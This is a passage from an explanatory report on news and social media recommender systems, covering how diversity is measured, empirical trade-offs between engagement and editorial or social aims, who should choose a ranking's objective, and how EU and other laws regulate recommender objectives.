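Nearly everyone tried to vary the topic or category, but their ideas of diversity otherwise differed. One employee of the broadcaster took diversity to mean that different viewers get different programmes, used "pluralism" for looking at one topic from several perspectives, and said that colleagues tended to mix the two. Sending viewers different programmes raises Fragmentation, while showing everyone the same debate lowers it. At the library, some were content for people to read only comics, while others wanted to steer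 them towards more highbrow books. Several people wanted recommendations to be "diverse enough", but none of the organisations had settled what counted as enough.

Some also found diversity inside a single item, such as a political programme with guests from most of the major parties. Any measure that gives each item one label would miss this.

The broadcaster had gone furthest towards a numerical measure. Its recommender balanced personal relevance against a "public value score" that came from a daily survey. The survey asked viewers whether programmes they had recently watched included, for example, certain population groups or several perspectives. This spares editors from scoring every programme, but it replaces their judgement with the impressions of people who chose to watch.

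The news organisation relied more on people. Readers of its app always arrived at a front page that editors had arranged, and the editors could switch the recommender off at any time. It treated diversity mainly as a matter for reporters, who should cover several perspectives in the first place. The twelve interviews show that a newsroom can't simply look up the right measure. They are too few to establish how common any of these views is, and the choice of items influenced which features people mentioned.

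Kareem and colleagues spoke to 15 engineers and product owners at nine organisations, including the BBC, Der Spiegel and the Los Angeles Times. Almost all of them mentioned business rules, which are fixed instructions that filter or reorder what a model recommends. At one organisation, engineers had written these rules with editors. At another, a rule removed political titles from certain recommendations to avoid promoting one political persuasion, but different teams had written similar rules in different ways. Such a rule avoids taking sides by showing less politics, so it doesn't help an editor who wants more council news.

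Measures of similarity and diversity can miss problems that editors notice. One recommender matched a story about arson attacks on a New York synagogue with an article about Holocaust Memorial Day. Editors told the engineers that this "might be inappropriate", and the engineer who described the case in an interview agreed that stories about Jewish people should not automatically link to the Holocaust. (It is unclear from the interview whether anyone removed the match.) The recommendation was good by similarity of subject. It might even have improved the Alternative Voices score, which counts mentions of minority people regardless of how or why an article mentions them. Vrijenhoek and colleagues acknowledged that weakness when they proposed the measure.

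Editors can also defer to the data. At another organisation, staff show editors the data when an article the editors expected to do well fails to attract young readers. This may correct a mistaken guess about the audience, but it doesn't show that the article was unimportant.

### When a measure becomes a target

Helberger quotes a warning from the media scholars Raul Ferrer-Conill and Edson Tandoc that available metrics become proxies for journalistic ideals, "especially for overworked journalists". They were writing about audience figures, but the warning could also apply to a diversity score. Once the site has to reach 20% council news, its staff may stop asking whether a council story deserves the space.

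The news site could easily reach a perfect score in a way the editor would hate. Two short notices about car-park resurfacing give a divergence of 0, as would two investigations of the library closure. The target is also too low on the day of the library vote and too high in August, when the council is not sitting. An editor would notice these problems without needing a rule for each.

Research systems can already meet such targets readily. *D-RDW* (2025) presents a news recommender that its developers can steer towards a chosen mix, and reports top scores on almost all the RADio measures. Because the articles in its dataset mentioned political parties unequally, the developers aimed for a large divergence from that dataset. But a list that mentions parties even more unequally can also diverge from it. The system's targets make that unlikely here, but the divergence score alone could not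 rule it out.

Vrijenhoek and colleagues, who created RADio, say that its measures are not meant as thresholds for diverse recommendations, yet they would ideally like recommenders to optimise for the measures. They warn that careless use could lead to "ethics-washing", where a newsroom keeps an empty measure merely to tick a box, and that outsiders could learn to exploit the scores.

These are strong reasons to keep reviewing a target, but not to keep the existing page. The news site already has a measured target, clicks, and refusing to measure council news would leave clicks as the only one. An editor also can't inspect every page on a site that gives each visitor a different one. The editor used judgement in setting the target at 20% and can explain and revise it, and a monthly figure would show whether the site had kept to it.

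The site can also check whether the measure still tracks what the editor cares about. Each week, editors could grade a random sample of pages without seeing the pages' scores. If they kept giving poor grades to pages with a divergence near 0, the site would know that its software was filling the quota with car-park notices, and could change what counts as council news. This works for recurring faults in the mix, but would be little help with a match like the one between the synagogue attack and Holocaust Memorial Day, which may happen only once and which someone has to be able to remove immediately.

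## Measuring what the missing aim costs in engagement

The news site's owner can calculate how many clicks the site would lose by meeting the editor's target of two council stories. Each council story replaces a celebrity story and loses 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04 clicks per visit, so two would take the page from 0.60 clicks per visit to 0.52, a fall of 13%. This is easy to work out because the example gives every click rate. On a real site, someone has to measure the effect, and sometimes clicks stay the same or rise.

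### The trade-off curve

Suppose that council stories differ in appeal. Visitors click the best one, about the library, 5% of the time they see it, and the next four 4%, 3%, 2% and 1% of the time. Celebrity stories all stay at 6%. If the site always picks the most popular council stories first, it can get these results:

| Council stories on the page | Most clicks per visit | Clicks lost by adding the last one |
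|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | – |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

Plotted with council stories along the bottom and clicks up the side, these points form a trade-off curve, which economists call a Pareto frontier. It shows the most engagement obtainable at each level of another aim, and its slope shows how much engagement the site loses for a little more of that aim. Here the curve is nearly flat at first and then gets steeper, because the site starts with the swaps that lose the fewest clicks. The loss of 0.05 clicks from adding a fifth council story is therefore no reason for the owner to reject the first, which loses far fewer.

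A page can also lie below the curve. If the site ran two council stories but chose the two least popular, it would get 0.48 + 0.03 = 0.51 clicks. Running the three most popular council stories instead would give it more council news and more clicks, 0.54. Once a page is on the curve, the owner can have more council news only by accepting fewer clicks. The curve doesn't show which of its points is best.

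Technical bias can put a system below its trade-off curve between engagement and the missing aim. The site whose model underrated council stories could increase both clicks and council news by correcting the model. A complaint purely about conflicting objectives concerns a system at the end of its curve where engagement is at its maximum.

Researchers trace a curve by combining the two aims in a weighted sum, finding the best ranking for each weight, and plotting the results. In *Balancing Competing Objectives for Welfare-Aware Machine Learning with Imperfect Data*, Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that this method finds every point on the curve, provided the system may choose at random between policies. They applied it to 39,817 YouTube videos, basing the engagement score on a video's views and the quality score on a model's estimate of how likely the video was to promote a debunked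 conspiracy theory.

Near the point of maximum engagement, giving up 0.1% of engagement raised average quality by 1.0%. Once 80% of the weight was on quality, a 0.9% gain in quality reduced engagement by 6.5%, which is about 70 times as much engagement lost for the same gain in quality.

This estimate is weakened by its reliance on views that YouTube's own recommender had helped to produce. Nobody tested whether people would watch the better videos if YouTube promoted those instead. Rolf and colleagues also prove that a system working from imperfect predictions can never do better than the trade-off curve for perfect predictions. Some of the apparent conflict between the two aims may therefore come from poor prediction of one or the other.

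### Spotify podcasts and a German news site

Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) ran a randomised experiment on Spotify for *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*. Everyone received podcast recommendations meant to increase listening. One group's recommendations were based on the music each person had played, while the other group saw podcasts that were popular with people of similar age and background. Personalisation increased podcast streams by 28.9%. It also reduced the variety in each person's listening and increased variety across the service, as Bengani and colleagues describe.

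Engagement therefore conflicted with variety for each listener but not with variety across all listeners. The experiment also compared only two rankings, so it shows what happened when Spotify pursued listening alone but not how much listening Spotify would have to give up for variety. A third ranking that mixed personal choices with a few popular podcasts from other genres might have kept most of the extra streams with a much smaller loss of variety, but Holtz and colleagues did not test one.

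*The Editor and the Algorithm*, by Claussen, Peukert and Sen, compares a human editor with a personalised recommender at a German news site. The recommender attracted more clicks when it had enough data about the reader, but the editor did better when the site had little data about the reader or when there was breaking news. More data helped the recommender, with quickly diminishing returns.

Personalisation also narrowed the range of news that people read. The recommender would get fewer clicks than the editor from new visitors and on days with big news, so the site could use the editor's choices in those cases without giving up clicks for variety. For regular readers on ordinary days, it would still have to choose between the two. Like the Spotify study, this one compared two ways of choosing, so it can't show what a recommender built for both clicks and variety would achieve.

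### Credible news on Reddit

In *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, Moehring (2023) estimated a whole trade-off curve between two aims, engagement and news credibility, for Reddit's largest politics community. People there post links to news articles and discuss them underneath, so Moehring used comments to measure engagement. The credibility aim was a larger share of comments on articles from credible publishers, as judged by combining six organisations' ratings.

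Posts near the top of a page get more comments partly because they are near the top, and partly because Reddit puts appealing posts there. To separate the two effects, Moehring used ranking code that Reddit had published, which scored each post by its votes and age. When two neighbouring posts have similar scores, a small difference decides which comes first, although the posts are probably about equally appealing. By comparing such pairs, Moehring estimated that moving from second place to first increases a post's comments by 43.6%.

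Moehring then built a model in which a user comments on a post only after seeing it, with a probability that depends on the user's tastes. The model predicts how many comments users would have made if the same 25 posts had appeared in a different order. A ranking that takes account of credibility multiplies the score of every post from a less credible publisher by a number between 0 and 1, where 1 gives the ranking that maximises engagement and 0 puts all those posts at the bottom without removing them.

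| Ranking of the same posts | Articles each user comments on | Share from credible publishers |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 47.9 | 79% |
| Reddit's own | 54.0 | 79% |
| Most engagement, same order for everyone | 65.2 | 80% |
| Most engagement, personalised | 66.4 | 79% |
| Full promotion of credible publishers, personalised | 63.0 | 90% |

Moving from the most engaging personalised ranking to full promotion of credible publishers cuts engagement by 5.0%. A milder version cuts it by 2.0% and raises the credible share by 6.8 percentage points. The credible share therefore rises by 3.4 points for each 1% of engagement lost in moving to the milder version, and by about 1.4 points for each further 1% lost in moving to full promotion. A retitled version of the analysis, *Personalization, Engagement, and Content Quality on Social Media*, also reports a substantial gain for a small loss.

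Reddit was not using the most engaging ranking. Compared with the order it used, fully promoting credible publishers would have raised engagement by 16.6% and those publishers' share by 11 percentage points. Reddit could therefore have satisfied a critic who wanted more credible news while gaining comments.

Reddit wasn't necessarily making a mistake. Moehring describes its formula as prioritising simplicity and transparency, and a system that looks wasteful on a curve with only two aims may be serving others. The curve also leaves out a drawback of promoting credible publishers, at least for a critic who wants political variety. When Moehring sorted publishers into five bands by political slant, the average user's favourite band accounted for 29.0% of their engagement under Reddit's ranking and 30.9% under full promotion of credible publishers.

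These are predictions from a model, since no Reddit user ever saw the alternative rankings. The model covers people who had commented on at least 25 articles, and most readers never comment that much. It also holds the supply of articles fixed. If Reddit had promoted credible publishers, people might have posted more of those publishers' articles, and the loss in engagement could have been lower than 5%.

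### More clicks and more variety at Aftenposten

*Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which engagement and diversity rose together. The test ran for 34 days from 30 November 2023 at the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten, with about 58,000 subscribers who read the paper on their phones. Half kept the existing front page, which ranked articles the same way for everyone. For the other half, 20% of each article's ranking score came from a prediction of the reader's interests.

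Readers of the personalised page clicked 60.1% of the articles that appeared on their screens, compared with 52.4% for the other group, a relative rise of 14.6%. Both rates are high partly because the analysis left out articles that nobody clicked. Most of the rise came from less scrolling, as readers found what they wanted sooner. The number of articles each person saw fell by 11.7%, while the number they clicked rose by only 1.17%, from 11.79 to 11.92 over the whole test.

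The diversity results also need care because they are totals for thousands of people. On an average day, the personalised group as a whole saw 245 different articles, compared with 142 for the other group, and its views and clicks were spread slightly more evenly across the paper's sections. But showing people different pages naturally increases the number of articles that at least one person sees. Each person's choices could still have become less varied, as they did at Spotify.

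The share of each reader's clicks that went to the most popular articles fell slightly, from 87.6% to 84.0%, though readers could still have been reading about fewer subjects.

Aftenposten improved a crude way of predicting clicks, and variety across its readership rose as a side effect, so this was not a test of adding an editorial aim to an engagement ranking. Editors placed the first four articles and three or four more by hand, and chose the pool from which software filled the rest, up to 90% of the page. The software's old score gave 50% of the weight to popularity, 25% to an article's past click rate and 25% to recency, which included a news value set by journalists. In the new score, recency counted for only 20%. The share based on clicks in some form rose from 75% to 80%, because the software also learned each reader's interests from clicks.

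Some of the extra clicks may also have shifted from elsewhere on the page, which the analysis would have missed because it excluded articles placed by editors. Holzleitner and colleagues describe a 2010 Google News test with this problem. Better recommendations got 30% more clicks, but total clicks on the homepage did not rise, so the recommendations had apparently drawn readers away from other sections.

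### Fresher news at a Dutch newspaper

According to Holzleitner and colleagues, Feng Lu and colleagues worked in 2019 with a Dutch financial newspaper whose journalists wanted its recommendations to be "dynamic", mainly by including more recent articles. In a 10-day test with about 1,108 readers, those who got the adjusted recommendations saw newer articles, and also more varied and surprising ones, while accuracy did not change significantly.

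Readers of financial news probably value recency, so it was unlikely to conflict with engagement. The test was also too small to rule out a moderate conflict. If 20% of one half of the readers clicked a recommendation on a given day, the other half's figure would have to differ by nearly 5 percentage points before researchers could confidently rule out chance. A fall from 20% to 18%, a tenth of all clicks, would probably have gone unnoticed. Ten days of data narrow the range, but a finding of "no significant change" still doesn't show that engagement was unaffected.

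Lu and colleagues compared their software with editors' choices only on past data. In the live test, the comparison group got recommendations based on the content of articles, so here too the baseline was not a pure engagement ranking. The result therefore can't show how many clicks a site would lose by favouring recent articles if it already ranked them to get as many clicks as possible.

A large test in Japan comes closer to that situation. Iizuka and colleagues (2021) worked with the country's most popular news app, which shows adverts between articles. Low-quality articles often got many clicks, but people seldom read them to the end. Article clicks were also a poor proxy for what the app earned. Holzleitner and colleagues report that when the app restricted its personalised recommendations to high-quality articles, click-through rates and sales rose for every type of advert except those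 for dating apps and cars.

### Five rankings on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test so far of whether platforms can serve a social aim without losing engagement. The researchers recruited 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer. A browser extension rearranged their feeds for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election. Each person was randomly assigned to the platforms' usual rankings or to one of five alternatives, three of which had won a competition.

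Two of the alternatives only reordered posts and comments. One promoted "bridging" material, which showed qualities such as curiosity, compassion and reasoning, and the other also demoted insults, threats and outrage. "Challenging Stereotypes" replaced some political posts with ones that defied expectations, such as a conservative praising a Democrat. "Diverse Approval" replaced them with posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. "Add News" inserted articles from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum.

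The researchers measured polarisation by asking people how warmly they felt towards each party's supporters and how comfortable they would be having them as friends. Across all five rankings, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-point warmth scale, the gap between people's feelings towards their own side and the other side was about 40 points and shrank by 1.5. That is small, but Stray and colleagues point out that the gap has been growing by about 0.6 points a year, so the reduction would reverse about two and a half years of growth.

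The table gives the results for each ranking. The time and action figures combine the three platforms, where people spent about 8.5 minutes and took about six actions a day, such as likes and comments. An asterisk marks results that would arise less than one time in twenty if the ranking had no effect.

| Ranking | Polarisation (standard deviations) | Minutes per day | Actions per day | Reported experience (standard deviations) |
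|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote bridging | −0.015 | −0.26 | +0.05 | −0.025 |
| Promote bridging, demote toxic | −0.042* | −0.06 | +0.19 | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | +0.06 | +0.64* | −0.064* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.30* | −0.55* | −0.010 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.03 | −0.08 | −0.068* |

The best support for the claim in the study's full title, "without Sacrificing Engagement", is that neither of the two rankings that clearly reduced polarisation caused a detectable overall loss of time or actions. Diverse Approval reduced engagement the most and had the smallest effect on polarisation. If reducing polarisation necessarily reduced engagement, one would expect the opposite pattern. However, Ranking Challenge cautions that the experiment was too small to tell the five rankings' effects on polarisation apart.

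The pooled figures support the title less well. Total actions did not change significantly, but time on the three platforms fell by 0.19 minutes a day, or about 2%. The data are compatible with anything from a loss of nearly 5% to a tiny gain. The result also depends on how long people had to keep the extension to be included. Stray and colleagues set the minimum at a week. With a two-day minimum, the fall would have been statistically significant, and with a two-week minimum it would have been smaller and clearly insignificant.

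The total for the three platforms also hides losses on two of them. People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook (about 7%) and 0.20 fewer on Reddit (about 11%), but 0.32 more on X (about 11%). Facebook's owner gets nothing from extra time on X, so for Facebook and Reddit the title is wrong, at least for use on a computer. The rise on X suggests that its ranking was not maximising the time these people spent there. Ranking Challenge says the team doesn't know why the platforms differed.

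The pooled changes in time and actions are almost identical, to three decimal places, to those for the two bridging rankings alone, so they may describe only those two. Taking a simple average of the five separate estimates instead keeps the direction of change the same on each platform but reduces the gain on X from 0.32 minutes to 0.13. Across the three platforms together, it gives a loss of 0.12 minutes.

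Participants also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations, when asked whether they had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively or seen something "bad for the world". Most of the decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest this may be because bad news and contrary opinions can be unpleasant, and because both rankings showed people posts from accounts they had not chosen to follow. The researchers also found no evidence from their quiz that Add News made people better informed.

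The extension could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so the full effect on polarisation may be larger. For the same reason, we can't tell from the experiment whether people who spent less time on Facebook at their computers made up for it on their phones.

### Why the results differ

The effect of a new ranking on engagement depends a lot on where the system starts. The ranking that promoted bridging posts and demoted toxic ones used the same formula on all three platforms, but it increased time on X by 16% and cut time on Facebook by about 7%. We would expect a difference like this if Facebook's feed was close to its trade-off curve and X's was well below its own, although the two platforms also differ in their users and posts.

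Researchers can remove this uncertainty by building the baseline themselves. Northwestern University (2026) describes an eight-week experiment on the social network Bluesky with 2,000 Democrats and Republicans. One group got a feed designed to maximise predicted engagement, one got the newest posts first, and one got a diversified feed. The university reports that diversification cut exposure to toxic content while preserving people's enjoyment of the platform. A platform could still lose some engagement even if people enjoy it as much as before.

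The choice of measure can reverse a result even when nothing else changes. In the news site example, a tenth of visitors click council stories 11% of the time and the rest 1%. If the site shows the first group ten council stories and everyone else ten celebrity stories, the average page gets 0.1 × 1.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.65 clicks, up from 0.60 when everyone saw celebrity stories. Council news goes from none of the slots to 10%. Measured across the site, clicks and diversity both rise, as they did at Aftenposten.

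The editor wants two council stories on every page, but nine in ten visitors still get none. Giving those visitors two each would cut the average to 0.56 clicks and lose the site 14% of its clicks, so by this measure the aims conflict.

Averages can also hide a conflict that affects only some users. On Reddit, the most engaging personalised ranking left the average credible share unchanged at 79%. But the share fell for 41.3% of users, in some cases by more than 10 points, and these were mostly people who already engaged with less credible publishers.

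Short tests mostly measure first reactions, and when YouTube demoted trashy videos, those reactions exaggerated the loss of engagement. Short tests can also understate the loss if people tire of a worse feed slowly. Stray and colleagues argue that users take about three months to adjust, and their experiment allowed for this. The tests at Aftenposten (34 days) and the Dutch newspaper (10 days) were too short to do so, and neither measured whether subscribers stayed.

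The news site could quickly measure how many clicks it immediately loses by showing council news. It would randomly show visitors pages with zero, one or two council stories, and about 10,000 visits to each version would be enough to detect a loss of 0.04 clicks per visit. The effect on subscriptions would take far longer to measure.

Even an accurate measure of lost engagement may not show who is worse off. Add News did not detectably reduce the total time spent on the platforms, but its users reported worse experiences. Aftenposten's readers had to scroll less, but the same change would have reduced revenue at a site paid for every article shown. Promoting credible publishers on Reddit takes comments away from other publishers, whether or not the total number of comments changes.

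If the original news site earns 2 cents a click and gets 10,000 visits a day, the editor's two stories would cost the owner $16 a day. Readers would miss a few celebrity stories they would have enjoyed, and residents who benefited without visiting the site would give up nothing.

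## Deciding whose aims the system should serve

The editor's two council stories would cost the news site's owner $16 a day, and visitors would read council news about 400 times a day (10,000 visits × 2 stories × 2%). The owner, the readers and the residents can agree on these figures and still disagree about whether the site should run the stories. That disagreement is about whose wishes should count, so another experiment won't settle it.

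### The owner, the readers and the neighbours

Owners say that choosing what goes on a front page is a publisher's job. Any selection of ten stories leaves others out, so someone has to decide which ones to run. They argue that a society with many publishers, each free to choose badly, is safer than one where an authority decides what every front page must carry, and that visitors who dislike a publisher's choices can go elsewhere.

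This is a good argument against letting a government write the page, but a weaker reply to the editor, who isn't a government. An owner can have the right to choose and still choose badly, so one who claims an editor's freedom has to accept the criticism that editors get. Operators sometimes avoid this criticism by saying that the algorithm merely reflects what users want. That amounts to denying that they exercise judgement, so they can't use this defence while also claiming an editor's freedom.

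The freedom to leave also protects people less than it seems to. People can't easily quit a social network while their friends stay on it, and a region may have only one news site. Nor does that freedom help residents who have never used a site but are affected by what their neighbours read on it.

Defenders of users instead object that outside aims are paternalistic. Adults who want ten celebrity stories shouldn't get eight because an editor disapproves of their taste. That objection is fair if the editor wants to improve the readers. But paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good, and this editor wants council news on the page for the sake of other residents.

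The readers could instead object that the site would be using them for somebody else's benefit. It would, but only slightly, since they would lose two celebrity stories and would not have to click on anything. Most sites already give space to advertisers on the same terms. The objection would be much stronger if the editor wanted to remove all celebrity news, or if hardly anyone read the council stories, because readers would then be giving something up for nothing.

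Critics often compare the effects of feeds on outsiders to pollution. A factory's owners and customers may both be happy with a deal that poisons the river for people downstream, and economists would make the factory pay for the damage. By the same reasoning, the council stories are worth running if the benefit to other residents from each reading is more than 4 cents ($16 divided by 400) plus whatever the reader loses.

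Local newspapers can benefit even people who don't read them. In *Financing Dies in Darkness?* (2020), Pengjie Gao, Chang Lee and Dermot Murphy found that when a local newspaper closed, local governments' long-run borrowing costs rose by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points. On $50 million of debt, that is $25,000 to $55,000 a year, which taxpayers owe whether or not they read the paper. Losing a whole newspaper is far worse than losing two slots on a homepage, so we can't use these figures to estimate what the slots are worth.

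The factory makes its neighbours worse off than if it had never existed, whereas a site full of gossip mostly just fails to help them, unless it has driven out a newspaper that covered the council. The comparison with pollution is more convincing for a feed that does harm, such as one that recommends extremist groups, as Facebook's own tools did. For the news site, the editor also needs to argue that it owes its region some public service.

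### Who gets to pick the objective

Kasy and the computer scientist Rediet Abebe argue that we should ask "who gets to pick the objective function", as well as how an algorithm treats people. They answer that it is usually whoever owns the data and the software. They add that history and political choices produced this arrangement, so it could be different.

They propose measuring power by inferring from decisions how much weight different people receive, just as the owner's decisions can be used to infer the value placed on a council click. Suppose each click is worth 1 unit to the reader who makes it, and each council click also brings the reader's neighbours 5 units in total. Let ω be the weight that the site gives to a neighbour's benefit compared with a reader's. A celebrity slot is then worth 0.06 and a council slot 0.02 × (1 + 5ω). The all-celebrity page is the best choice only if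 ω is at most 0.4, so the site is giving a neighbour's benefit no more than two-fifths the weight of a reader's.

The measure captures whose interests a decision serves, which is not quite the same as power. A child whose parents make every sacrifice for it has a very high weight but no say in their decisions. Kasy and Abebe call their measure only "one possible notion of power", and it depends on correct estimates of the benefits.

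According to their guide for auditors, an auditor has to choose a population before measuring anything, such as the people the algorithm deals with or everyone in the state or country. If an auditor of the news site counts only its visitors, the analysis leaves out residents who never visit.

The owner's best argument was that many publishers choosing freely are safer than one authority. When a few companies rank what billions of people see, that argument counts against the companies too. It doesn't justify giving the choice to a government, which would also be a single authority.

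### When outsiders disagree

So far the editor has been the only outsider with an aim. Suppose the site agrees to reserve two slots for the public good, and three equally large groups of residents disagree about how to fill them. The options are council news (C), minority voices (M) and health notices (H).

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants' association | C | M | H |
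| Community centre | M | H | C |
| Patients' group | H | C | M |

Two groups out of three prefer C to M, two prefer M to H, and two prefer H to C. Whatever the site picks, a majority would rather have something else. If the residents vote first between C and M and then put the winner against H, health notices (H) win. If they start with M and H, council news (C) wins. Whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the outcome, and the losers will have some reason to call it biased.

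Both left and right accuse the social media platform X of bias in its ranking, and a change that satisfied either side would look like favouritism to the other. An operator can't avoid choosing whose aims to serve, because even a page ranked by clicks serves the people who want clicks.

Groups can sometimes do better by bargaining than by voting. They could take turns or have one slot each, and a report on how the library closure would affect disabled residents might satisfy all three. Bargaining works less well when one side wants to stop the other being heard.

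### Missions, negotiations, panels and votes

The simplest procedure is for the operator to publish a mission and let people hold it to that mission. A mission can change what the system is built to optimise. Facebook adopted a new mission in June 2017, to "bring the world closer together", and introduced its "meaningful social interactions" formula about seven months later. But outsiders had no part in choosing that mission, and an owner who writes a mission can rewrite it. A mission binds a public broadcaster more firmly because the broadcaster doesn't write its own charter.

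Negotiation among the affected groups has worked on a small scale. For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes donated food to local organisations. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each helped build a model of how they would choose a recipient. For every donation, the models ranked the possible recipients, and the software added up the rankings to produce a recommendation. Lee and colleagues report that this made food distribution fairer and that participants found the process fairer too. But the groups shared the aim of feeding people, and somebody still had to decide how much each group's vote should count.

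A citizen panel gives a random sample of people evidence and time to discuss it, then asks for their conclusions. This suits third-party complaints because a panel can include people who never use the product. In 2022 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a forum on bullying in virtual worlds with more than 6,000 people in 32 countries. It showed that a company can consult a large, varied group about a difficult policy. But Meta kept the final decision, so the forum didn't test whether a panel can control a company, and its subject wasn't ranking.

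From 2009, Facebook let its users vote on changes to its governing policies, and the result was binding if 30% of active users took part. In December 2012 about 669,000 people voted, and 88% opposed the company's plans, which included abolishing the votes. Turnout was far below the required number of around 300 million, so Facebook went ahead. Even with enough turnout, the vote would have left out everyone who wasn't on Facebook.

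For the news site, a panel of 30 residents drawn by lot would probably be the best of these. The panel could choose between one, two and three council stories after seeing the click figures. The owner would have to agree in advance to follow the panel's advice, and only a legislature could force an unwilling owner to do so.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closest to regulating objectives directly. Article 27, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires online platforms to set out "the main parameters used in their recommender systems". According to the law firm Freshfields, platforms need not disclose how they weight individual parameters. X could therefore tell users that it counts likes and copied links without revealing how much more a copied link counts.

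Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess the "systemic risks" they create, including how their recommenders contribute, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. The listed risks include harm to users' mental health, but also harm to third parties through negative effects on civic discourse, elections and media pluralism. The Act doesn't prescribe what a recommender should maximise, but the platform must assess and limit the harm its chosen objective does to other people.

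None of this would help the editor, because the Act's recommender duties apply only to platforms that distribute content from their users, and the news site's homepage carries its own reporters' stories.

Enforcement has only gradually extended to ranking. In October 2024 the European Commission asked YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok how their recommenders affect elections, mental health and minors, as the DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA* recounts. That December, after Romania's presidential vote, it opened a case on TikTok's handling of election risks, including those from its recommender. Fines have mostly been for other things. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 over matters such as its misleading blue ticks, and AliExpress €550 million in July 2026 over unsafe and illegal goods, as Chávarri (2026) reports in *La Comisión Europea multa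 con 550 millones a AliExpress*.

The shopping platform Temu was fined for faults in its risk assessment rather than in its recommender. Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, a review for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, explains that Temu had relied on general information about online shopping and had not properly examined whether its own recommender amplified illegal products.

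On 6 November 2026 the European Commission went further and preliminarily found TikTok's "For You" feed in breach. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes how the feed shows people more of whatever they interact with, even when the content is about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials called the finding their first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based ranking and, to their knowledge, the first in the world.

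Investigators analysed around 20,000 videos and focused on ones that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, because the alleged harm comes from repetition. They concluded that TikTok's measures for varying the feed don't work, and that pressing "not interested" stops helping after a while. The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users say they want instead of signals such as how long they watch.

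Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that TikTok rated the remaining risk as "Medium" in its own assessment, partly based on how many rule-breaking videos it had removed. TikTok's measures against repetition deal with videos that don't break the rules, so the number of removals can't show whether those measures work.

These findings are preliminary. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), which concerns a separate case about scam adverts, explains that the company can inspect the evidence and reply. The Commission can impose a fine, of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, only if it confirms its view.

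The TikTok case is about users whom the feed serves badly. A system based on users' explicit wishes would still give ten celebrity stories to a reader who asked for them. The Romanian case is closer to a third-party complaint, because a manipulated election affects people who have never used TikTok.

European rules for children deal more directly with what a recommender is built to optimise. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, the Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors were the first regulatory framework to distinguish users' clicks and scrolling from the preferences they state. The European Parliament has also called for a ban on engagement-based recommenders for minors, but its resolution has no legal force (*Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*).

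In September 2026 the Commission proposed binding rules, the KIDS Act, which Parliament has yet to decide on. Accounts of its recommender rule differ. Martin describes a ban on relying "solely" on engagement signals, whereas Rijo (2026), in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*, writes that systems must drop implicit engagement signals for minors. A platform could comply with the first version by adding one survey question to its formula, but the second would require it to stop using viewing time. The rules could also affect some adults. Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* that the duties on social networks and video platforms apply by default until the provider has established that a user is over 18.

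### Laws that favour particular content

Some laws require a service to promote material for society's sake, as the editor wants. Under the EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive, at least 30% of a streaming service's catalogue must be European works, and the service must give them prominence. The directive also lets member states ensure the prominence of services "of general interest". The UK's Media Act 2024 provides for public broadcasters' apps to be easy to find on smart televisions.

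Lawmakers have been more cautious about ranking itself. Canada's Online Streaming Act of 2023 lets the broadcasting regulator make orders about the "discoverability" of Canadian programmes but forbids it to require a specific algorithm, so the regulator can set the aim while the company decides how to meet it. In July 2025 the UK regulator Ofcom recommended making public service content prominent on YouTube, which would bring this kind of duty much closer to an engagement-ranked feed.

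These laws explicitly favour one party's aim over others, so people may call them biased. A small independent producer may lose its place on the screen to a public broadcaster with a far larger budget. Governments can also abuse a power to define what the public ought to see, so it matters whether an independent body applies the definition.

Germany's Interstate Media Treaty of 2020 forbids the most influential search engines and social networks from discriminating against journalism. Under the treaty, a platform discriminates if it systematically departs from its own published criteria without good reason, or if the criteria themselves unfairly and systematically hinder journalism. A platform that says it ranks by clicks, and does so, would pass the first test, so a complaint about its aims would have to rely on the second.

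### A right to switch the ranking off

Governments that don't want to choose an aim can leave the choice to users. *My Feed, My Way* (2026), a media release from the Prime Minister of Australia dated 8 September, sets out a plan to make social media platforms notify new and existing users and let them choose whether their default feed shows personalised recommendations or only the friends and creators they follow. The choice is for people over 16, and companies that breach the wider "duty of care" could face penalties of up to A$109.2 million. The government opened a consultation on the draft law and said it would introduce the law to Parliament before the end of the year.

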